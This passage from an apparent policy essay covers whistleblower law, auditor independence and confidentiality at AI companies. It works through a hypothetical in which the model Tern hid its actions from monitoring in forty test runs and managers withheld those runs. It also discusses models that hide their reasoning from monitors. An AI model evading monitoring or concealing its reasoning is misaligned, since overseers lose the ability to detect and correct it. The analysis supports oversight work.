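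Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that this kind of pressure has achieved a remarkable amount given how little effort people have put into it. Companies fear that their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. That seems right when a well-known researcher or many employees leave, but Aldgate might barely notice the loss of one monitoring engineer.

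If she resigned, she would give up her salary, any unvested equity and her access to the logs, and she would still owe Aldgate confidentiality. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Resigning with ten days left would also be badly timed, because the launch manager would probably explain the forty runs to her replacement.

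### Reporting to an authority under SB 53

A confidential report lets an official examine the evidence without showing it to Aldgate's competitors. The engineer should have facts that a stranger can check and a reason to think Aldgate won't fix the problem in time, and the problem should involve a law or danger that the official is responsible for. California lets employees go to the authorities first, but officials will probably find her more credible if she has already raised the problem within the company.

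Before SB 53, California already protected employees who reported lawbreaking. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the bill gave AI developers new legal duties, whose breach employees can now report, and protected some employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken.

An employee's protection depends on her job. Any employee may report a violation of SB 53, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, an unreported incident or a breach of the published framework. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk and nobody has broken the law. LawAI notes that courts could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Aldgate's engineer almost certainly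 qualifies because she monitors models for dangerous behaviour, but a salesperson who overhears the same facts probably doesn't.

She must have "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, which means she must know facts that would lead a reasonable person in her position to believe it. She keeps her protection even if an innocent explanation turns up later. The logs and the launch manager's email would probably be enough, but a rumour would not.

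The threshold for a catastrophic risk is much harder to meet. She would have to report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from such a risk. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than fifty victims or $1 billion in damage, and nobody can confidently calculate from forty runs whether the risk reaches it. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths appears not to count, and neither does a cyberattack that a human directs, whatever its size. New York protects employees who report a danger of significant harm to even one person.

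A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She can report a violation of law to any government or law enforcement agency. Neither list includes journalists or independent researchers.

The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger if nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' incident reports but has no clear power to make them change anything. An employee who has evidence of both a danger and a violation should therefore lead with the violation.

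A large developer must send monthly updates to anyone who uses its anonymous internal channel, and tell the directors about reports and responses every quarter. Monthly updates are too slow when a release is ten days away. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel. But if somebody discovers who she is and punishes her, she can claim protection from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her report. A sincere employee with little evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim.

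An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it. Once she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule helps her more than the official fine, which is at most $10,000 per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that amount in about ten minutes.

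Several groups who might spot a danger first have little or no protection. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is an employee. Evaluation firms have no protection from retaliation either, even for helping a government investigation. LawAI also points out that spouses have no protection, which matters in the San Francisco area, where both partners often work in AI.

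### European law and the federal bill

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects many of these people. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of violations of the act. In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create similar protections in federal law.

| | California, including SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
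| Who has protection | Employees | Employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, former staff and job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation through their own work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Violations of law; for covered employees, also certain catastrophic risks | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities and failures to respond to specific dangers |
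| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Telling the public | Generally unprotected | Protected under strict conditions | No specific protection |

The directive does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no listed law. This gap matters less because many safety failures would also violate the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A greater problem for Aldgate's engineer is that European law probably offers little help to someone whom an American company dismisses in California.

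The federal bill would protect an employee who reports that her company failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, without SB 53's threshold of fifty victims. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the bill in May 2025, had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Unless Congress passes it before the term ends in January, supporters will have to introduce it again. The political climate may be different then, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

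Another bill could weaken California's protections indirectly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the House's FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If that removed the duties in SB 53, employees would have no breach of it to report. One of the bill's sponsors published a summary in November under which more protective state laws would survive, so the effect is uncertain. Utah's legislators considered giving AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but their bill failed in the state senate after the White House opposed it.

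### Telling an outside expert

An outside expert might be able to tell the engineer within an hour whether forty delayed logs are significant. Consulting one is reasonable if nobody inside the company will give her an independent answer and the expert can keep a secret. She can often ask without revealing anything confidential, for example by describing the general pattern without naming Tern or explaining how Aldgate's monitoring works. If Aldgate has assigned her to answer its auditor's questions, she can do so within the limits of that assignment without overriding any rule.

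The law gives her very little protection beyond that. The trade-secret immunity covers a confidential disclosure to a lawyer about a suspected violation, but not to a friendly scientist. So she should see a lawyer first, and the lawyer can advise her on whether to involve an expert.

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner led to a dispute over whether he was fired for leaking information or for raising security concerns. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in April 2024 that the company had fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Both sides knew which document was in dispute. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises his account, in which he had also refused to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation. He says he was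 really dismissed for taking concerns about weak security to the board. OpenAI has said that these concerns did not lead to his departure.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 is harder to judge. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, talked to outsiders as part of their jobs. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni was trying to persuade developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, which staff can check for signs of misbehaviour, but newer designs may reason for longer while writing down less.

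Both men were in contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal. Separately, METR hired Greenblatt to help it interpret the logs of the attack. Korbak said he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

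On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and the third researcher, Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on a setting that deleted messages after a set time. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

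The three fired researchers describe different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he complained that he had received no details and nothing in writing. According to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Balesni says he heard that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email.

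An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

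On 8 October, a week after the dismissals, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to The Information and argue that the leak damaged their own efforts to reach an agreement between companies. They write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. They say Balesni checked with his managers and discussed his work with executives and board members. They also say that Wang had access to the executive's email for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove this access when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive email. They urge OpenAI to embed outside assessors as it had promised, preserve its ability to monitor models and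 set clear rules for employees who work with outside organisations.

OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. They said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They agreed that the whole industry must commit to keeping models monitorable. They would not discuss individual cases further.

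Nobody outside knows what information the researchers supposedly mishandled, who received it, which written rule they broke or what the deleted messages contained. The source of the leak is also unknown, and Greenblatt denies it was him. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

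The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR has not come true. METR was one of four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, according to thezvi. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worried that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors the truth, which is much harder to check.

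### Why a developer guards its designs

OpenAI had good reason to take the suspected leak seriously. Security software can detect the movement of the enormous files that hold a model's weights, but an engineer can memorize the idea behind a new design. Once a competitor knows it, OpenAI can't get it back. Anthropic made a similar judgement in October when it gave METR wide access to its systems but told employees not to share model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks. Theft is also a realistic worry. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that, weeks earlier, authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms.

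Leaking a dangerous design can also make everyone less safe. If a technique makes models more powerful and harder to monitor, publishing it helps other developers build such models, which the three researchers had good reason to want to prevent.

Secrecy also protects trust within teams. A safety team needs colleagues to share unfinished and embarrassing results, and they will be slower to do so if they expect to see those results in the press. Disappearing messages make this worse because nobody can check afterwards what left the company. Korbak calls such messages a "basic security best practice", and they do protect against someone who later steals the phone, but they may also have deleted the best evidence in Korbak's favour.

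These arguments are strong for technical designs and weaker for their effects. OpenAI could tell an outsider how much less of its reasoning a model reveals, without explaining how to build the model. As thezvi accepts, a company can also have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public. But those reasons don't explain why OpenAI couldn't tell the researchers themselves, in writing, what they had done.

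### If OpenAI is right, and if the researchers are

If the researchers passed secret design details to an outsider without permission, they overrode a confidentiality rule, and neither threshold test would excuse them on the known facts. Nobody has shown that approving Astra was intolerable even on the approvers' own estimates. Models that hide more of their reasoning may well make disasters more likely, but that is a concern about the direction of the whole industry. There is also no public evidence that anyone deceived the approvers about Astra's design. Balesni could also take his concerns to senior people, since he says he discussed his proposal with a board member and an executive. The researchers say they followed the rules and don't claim that they had grounds for an override.

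If that defence is true, they overrode nothing, and the main question is whether OpenAI punished them for their safety work. Even if it did, they might struggle to win under California's whistleblower law, because arguing for an agreement between companies isn't clearly the same as reporting a violation or a specific danger. They would have a better claim if they had also told a manager that, for example, Astra's release breached the published framework.

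If OpenAI gave a false reason for firing them, that would not undermine its approval of Astra either, unless it fired them to keep evidence from the board's safety committee.

Both sides may be partly right. In a post quoted by The Hans India, Balesni wrote that part of him hoped the episode was only a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. If Korbak used an unapproved app for assigned work while OpenAI was still writing the rules, a warning could have corrected the mistake. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so by its own standard it needed evidence of something worse to fire him. It may have that evidence. A retired judge whom both sides accept could examine it in private, which would protect the designs and give OpenAI's remaining employees a better idea of what conduct can get them fired.

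### Going public

Public disclosure needs the strongest justification because the employee can't take it back or choose who reads it. She should have evidence that would convince an impartial outsider, though De George required this only for a duty to go public, not for permission to do so. She should go public only if the danger is grave or the deception has continued despite her attempts to correct it, and only if no confidential route would be fast enough to help. Even then, she should publish only what people need to protect themselves or demand action.

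An employee who says that AI companies are moving too fast, without using confidential information, hasn't overridden a confidentiality rule, so the opinion needs no such justification.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies not to punish employees who disclose risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed. They sensibly conceded that once employees had an adequate anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, they should use it before going public. SB 53 has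 since provided part of such a process at large developers, but without an independent expert organisation.

The EU directive allows an employee to disclose a breach publicly if she has reported it to an authority, whether or not she reported it inside the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. The authority usually has three months, or six in justified cases. She may skip that wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also skip it if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

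These conditions would be a good moral guide for Aldgate's engineer even though the directive probably doesn't protect her. If customers will use Tern through Aldgate's own servers, the company can withdraw it within hours, and ten days' notice gives the authorities some chance to act. The case for speaking publicly would be much stronger if Aldgate planned to publish Tern's weights.

In the United States she would be taking a serious personal risk. The constitutional right to free speech restricts the government, so it generally won't stop a private employer from firing her. Aldgate could also sue her for breach of contract, and she would then have to rely on the public policy argument.

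### What to tell the attorney general about Tern

Suppose again that Aldgate is a large frontier developer, and that its published framework gives staff two weeks to investigate any test in which a model evades monitoring. More than two weeks have passed, the engineer can find no investigation, and the launch manager ordered an assistant to omit the runs. The engineer therefore has reasonable cause to believe that Aldgate has already violated SB 53. The attorney general can act on a violation, so his office is the right place to report it.

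| Recipient | What she provides | What she leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Her lawyer | The full story and the few documents that support it | Bulk copies of logs, passwords |
| Attorney general | A two-page chronology, the promise in the framework, the two emails, the relevant page of the safety case and the reference numbers of the forty runs | Tern's weights, training methods and the details of how Aldgate detects concealment |
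| Outside expert | A general question about delayed logs | Tern's name and all of Aldgate's documents |
| Journalist | Nothing at this stage | Everything confidential |

Until now she has rightly kept the evidence on Aldgate's systems. Reporting to the attorney general may justify copying a few documents, but she should ask her lawyer whether even that is necessary. She could instead describe the emails precisely enough for the attorney general's office to demand them from Aldgate. She should also mention any evidence against her claim, such as a colleague's view that the test software was faulty.

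An employee who copies the whole monitoring archive in case Aldgate deletes it may be liable for breaching a confidentiality agreement. Mary Cafasso copied almost eleven gigabytes of files from her employer, a defence contractor she suspected of defrauding the government. The files included trade secrets and privileged legal communications that had nothing to do with her allegations. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against her for breaching her confidentiality agreement. The judges saw some merit in a public policy exception for whistleblowers, but said an employee who relied on one would have to show that she reasonably needed to take the documents. Cafasso had taken far too much to show this.

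Copying thousands of irrelevant runs along with the forty relevant ones would also give Aldgate the legitimate reason for dismissal that it would need to prove in a retaliation case. Investigators might also take weeks to find the forty.

She can also take too little. If she reports only that managers are hiding safety problems, the attorney general won't know which records to demand. He needs dates, names and reference numbers so that his staff can demand the right ones before the release.

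Finally, she has to decide whether to tell Aldgate that she made the report. If she stays anonymous, the company may not know whom to punish. But if it dismisses her anyway, she will find it harder to prove that the report was the reason, because she must first show that Aldgate knew or suspected she had made it. Her earlier messages to the committee help her show this, since they already link her to the forty runs.

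## When an outside auditor may go beyond the agreed terms

Aldgate's auditor, an invented firm called Redmire, has also found the forty runs. Its testers asked the launch manager for every monitoring failure and received a list that he described as complete. When they compared it with the raw logs, they saw that it left out the forty runs. Redmire's report is due on the day Tern goes on sale.

If the engineer keeps quiet, outsiders remain uninformed, but if Redmire publishes a report that leaves out the runs, it reassures customers about something it has reason to doubt. An auditor therefore has a strong duty to keep its own report from misleading people, and a much weaker claim to publish everything it saw inside the company.

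### What binds an auditor

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* describes a contract, seen by the agency, that bars an evaluation firm from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business. If Redmire broke such a clause in its contract, Aldgate could sue for damages or ask a judge to stop publication.

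Good evaluators also set confidentiality rules for themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the nonprofit gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. For each evaluation, METR also makes a private copy of its software that only the people working on that evaluation can open.

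According to Reuters, developers feared that evaluators working inside a company could take its secrets to rivals, and developers and evaluators discussed having employees watch the evaluators as they work. Attackers could also steal secrets from an evaluator's own computers. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

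The need for future access probably restrains auditors more than any clause in their agreements does. METR is unusually independent financially, since it accepts no payment for risk assessments and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But the companies supply the access it needs for its work, and METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that they also provide tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models.

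METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledged in the report that its need for good relationships gave it a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though it stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak, marginal claims is good editing, but an evaluator that is reluctant to offend will also tend to judge more claims weak and marginal.

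Evaluators used to have even less freedom. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, and METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

### The terms that decide independence

An auditor needs to choose its own questions, because a company that chooses them can steer it away from a problem without lying. METR and Redwood Research had narrow access when they investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that the team could examine only one week of activity and answer only seven questions. The team had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that the team received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after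 pointing out gaps in the data.

Private conversations with staff matter because they can reveal things that everyone forgot to write down. Under its November agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may speak freely only to employees the company has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. This helps an auditor who already knows whom to ask for, but not someone like Aldgate's engineer, who might want to approach the auditor without her managers knowing.

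The right to publish without approval prevents a company from suppressing a report or bargaining over its wording. METR had this right for its *Frontier Risk Report*. It sent the four companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made only minor edits. But it had also let each company withdraw without public disclosure at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn.

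Finally, an auditor should be able to say publicly that a developer removed something from its report and that the auditor disagrees with the removal. Otherwise readers can't distinguish a complete report from a censored one. This right makes redactions much more tolerable, since a developer that removes too much will attract suspicion. But it can't make up for narrow questions or missing interviews.

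Evaluators have asked for most of this themselves. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In October, METR proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

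Both companies disputed this account at least in part. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval rights over full reports. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the sources were anonymous, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators' reports.

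On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Reuters reported that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

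Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is a large advantage over a list of approved contacts, because an employee who talks to METR on these terms is doing what the company asked.

METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider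 giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

A probation period for evaluators is reasonable, since a new firm may misunderstand what it sees or handle secrets carelessly. But an evaluator hoping for promotion has a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic could weaken that incentive by promoting firms on published criteria, such as accuracy and security, that don't depend on whether it liked their findings.

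Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The daily access is similar, but banks can't choose their inspectors the way Anthropic chose METR.

### OpenAI's pilot and its November agreements

OpenAI tried a more restrictive arrangement with METR and Redwood Research from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitored its own AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that they worked under escort, on devices that never left the building.

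OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary on 22 October, and OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from that summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier work. They expected more openness in future.

Earlier in October OpenAI had told Reuters that redacting confidential information was its standard practice and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The pilot's terms allowed less disclosure than that. OpenAI had good reason to hide the details of its monitoring, because an attacker could use them, but this did not justify stopping an evaluator from saying that something had been left out.

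OpenAI also redacted the report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood said they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They admitted that some of their judgements reflected a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. The investigators reached their own conclusions and disclosed the pressures on them, so one reader went too far in arguing that nobody should call such a report independent in any sense. But readers have more reason to trust the report's facts than its tone.

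The table compares four sets of terms.

| Arrangement | Access to staff | Publication | May the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, October | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No company approval | Yes, and it may dispute them |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Narrow investigations only | Anthropic must approve | Not stated in the announcement |
| OpenAI's pilot, July and August | Some technical staff | A broad summary | Not independently |
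| OpenAI and Apollo, November | Approved staff, others on request | Two reports | Yes, and it may explain their effect |

OpenAI's November terms are better than the pilot's on redactions but still fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September, because assessors can't read the company's internal chat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the outside teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The terms also differ between assessors. According to thezvi, Transluce, which is examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, while METR can set its own priorities within a single large training run.

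OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Short pilots are a sensible way to begin, but they would be easier to accept as a first step if OpenAI had given a date for the employee-like access.

### What Redmire should do about the forty runs

Redmire knows that the launch manager's list was wrong, but not whether the manager knew. It should ask him and the general counsel, who signed the audit contract, to correct the list in writing within two days. This gives the manager a chance to explain if he made an honest mistake, and makes it hard for him to claim a misunderstanding later if he didn't. If he sees the run numbers and still insists that the list is complete, that is the repeated and deliberate falsehood that the systematic deception test requires.

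Redmire should then write to the board's safety committee. Its client is Aldgate, not the launch manager, so it can tell Aldgate's directors what it found without breaching confidentiality. The committee has ignored the engineer for a week, but it will find it harder to ignore the same forty runs when they are reported by a second source that had never seen her memo.

If nobody corrects the record, Redmire should qualify its report. In financial auditing, a *qualified opinion* means the accounts are sound except for a stated problem, and a *disclaimer* means the auditor lacks the evidence to reach an opinion. In a qualified report, Redmire might write that it can't confirm Aldgate's claim to have investigated every monitoring failure. If the false list makes Redmire doubt everything else the launch manager supplied, a disclaimer would be more honest.

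If a company responds by withholding evidence, the auditor should say so, as Redmire's contract allows. None of these steps overrides an audit rule.

Redmire can also withdraw, so that Aldgate can't use its name to sell Tern. Evaluators sometimes decline to vouch for a model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* says that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But withdrawing silently would be almost useless, because customers would never learn of it and Aldgate could hire a firm that looks less closely. Redmire should at least announce that it has left and will publish no conclusion about Tern.

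The next step is to report to an authority. California's attorney general can act if Aldgate has breached its published framework. The federal trade-secret immunity covers Redmire's staff too, and a contract clause forbidding such a report would probably be void. Redmire should be willing to break that clause, but should take legal advice first.

Deception alone doesn't justify publishing what Aldgate has validly withheld, because Redmire can undo its own part in the deception by retracting or qualifying its report, without revealing how Tern or its monitoring works. Redmire could justifiably publish withheld material only if the danger failed the gross injustice test and no authority could act in time. The hospital version of Tern might meet both conditions. If Aldgate redacted the pilot study showing about twelve additional deaths a month, and no regulator would intervene before the hospitals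 began using Tern, Redmire could justifiably publish the death rate, but not Tern's architecture.

Even one such breach might make developers refuse access to all auditors, so that the public would learn less in the long run. Evaluators take this risk seriously, as METR and Redwood's worry about deterring developers shows. The risk is a good reason to accept a redaction that is merely annoying. But a company can safely deceive an auditor that will never break its terms, and customers gain little from the approval of an auditor that would keep silent about a lethal product.

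### One disputed redaction

Suppose Redmire chooses to publish a qualified report. Its draft says that Tern hid its actions in 40 of 4,000 test runs, or one in a hundred, whereas Aldgate's safety case assumes at most one in a thousand. The draft also explains how Tern hid them, and states that Aldgate first supplied an incomplete list and that an employee said she had told her managers about the runs in August. Aldgate asks Redmire to remove all of this.

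| Passage | Aldgate's objection | What Redmire should do |
|---|---|---|
| How Tern hid its actions | Attackers could copy the method | Remove it |
| Forty of 4,000 runs | The figure shows how often monitoring fails | Offer a less precise statement and dispute the removal publicly |
| The incomplete list | It comes from confidential correspondence | Keep the finding but don't quote the emails |
| The employee's remark | Aldgate has not confirmed it | Leave it out unless other evidence establishes it |

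The method is easy to use. Customers need to know that Tern can evade monitoring, but few of them need instructions for making it do so. Redmire should also delete any detail that could let a skilled attacker work out the method.

The figure is harder to settle. Aldgate is right that someone planning an attack could use the fact that monitoring misses one such attempt in a hundred, but customers deciding whether to trust Tern with their files need some idea of the rate. Redmire could offer to write that Tern evaded monitoring about ten times as often as Aldgate's safety case assumes. If the safety case is confidential, readers can't calculate the exact rate, but they learn that Aldgate approved the release on a badly mistaken assumption.

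If Aldgate refuses that as well, Redmire should comply and print a notice in place of the figure, because the contract lets Aldgate remove confidential evidence. The notice could say that Aldgate removed a measurement of how often Tern evades monitoring, that the measurement was important to Redmire's decision to qualify the report, and that Redmire considers the removal unjustified. It should also say that some of Aldgate's engineers blame faulty test software, so that Redmire doesn't leave out evidence against its own view while complaining about missing evidence.

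The contract doesn't let Aldgate remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and that includes the finding that the list is incomplete. Redmire established this by comparing the list with the logs, so the finding doesn't depend on anyone's private remark.

The employee's remark needs the most care. To publish it, Redmire would have to ask Aldgate for a formal attestation, as the rule for checking the accuracy of staff remarks requires. But the request would reveal the remark to Aldgate and could expose the employee, because only a few people could have made it. Redmire should therefore ask the employee before it asks the company, and should look for the August memo in the records it is entitled to see.

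Redmire can argue about these passages only because it has seen them. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for further evidence. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of an earlier report, and METR tried to indicate where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions. METR also published its original and updated reviews side by side, with an appendix on the differences, and METR (2026) promised a further update if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinion. Redmire should keep its versions in the same way, so that readers can compare them and see what changed after the company commented.

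Under the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot, Redmire couldn't have printed its notice. Redmire could still publish the remaining text if it gave a fair picture, but should refuse if the text would lead readers to think the monitoring worked.

### When financial auditors must break confidentiality

Financial auditors have the same basic problem, since they examine companies that hire them and could replace them. But legislators and professional bodies have settled in advance much of what Redmire has to work out for itself.

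Under section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, a listed company's auditor that learns of a possible illegal act must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential. The auditor must report its conclusions directly to the board if the act materially affects the accounts, managers and the board fail to put it right, and the failure is serious enough that the auditor expects to depart from its standard report or resign. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must resign or give its report to the SEC within another business day. An auditor that resigns must still give the SEC its report. Investors and the company can't sue the auditor over what it says in such a report.

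The sequence is well designed because the company has ample opportunity to correct itself but can't benefit from delay, and reporting to the authorities doesn't depend on the auditor's courage. Auditors seldom reach the last stage. The Government Accountability Office counted 29 reports to the SEC in roughly the first seven years. The number is probably low partly because the threat works and partly because auditors are reluctant to conclude that a paying client has broken the law.

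Outside the United States, many auditors follow International Standard on Auditing 250. Under this standard, an auditor who suspects a violation of law must investigate it, discuss it with managers and directors unless the law forbids that, and consider its effect on the audit opinion. The auditor must also determine whether law or professional ethics requires reporting it to an outside authority, or makes doing so appropriate.

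Since 2017 the international ethics code for accountants has allowed them to disclose a serious violation of the law to an appropriate authority even when no law requires it, unless disclosure would itself be illegal. Such disclosure doesn't breach the code's duty of confidentiality. In deciding whether to disclose, accountants should consider whether the law would protect them and the likely harm to investors, employees and the public. One of the code's examples is a company that is likely to sell products harmful to public health or safety. If accountants expect an imminent violation that would cause substantial harm, they may go to the authority immediately. Under the code, resigning is not a substitute for other action that may be needed.

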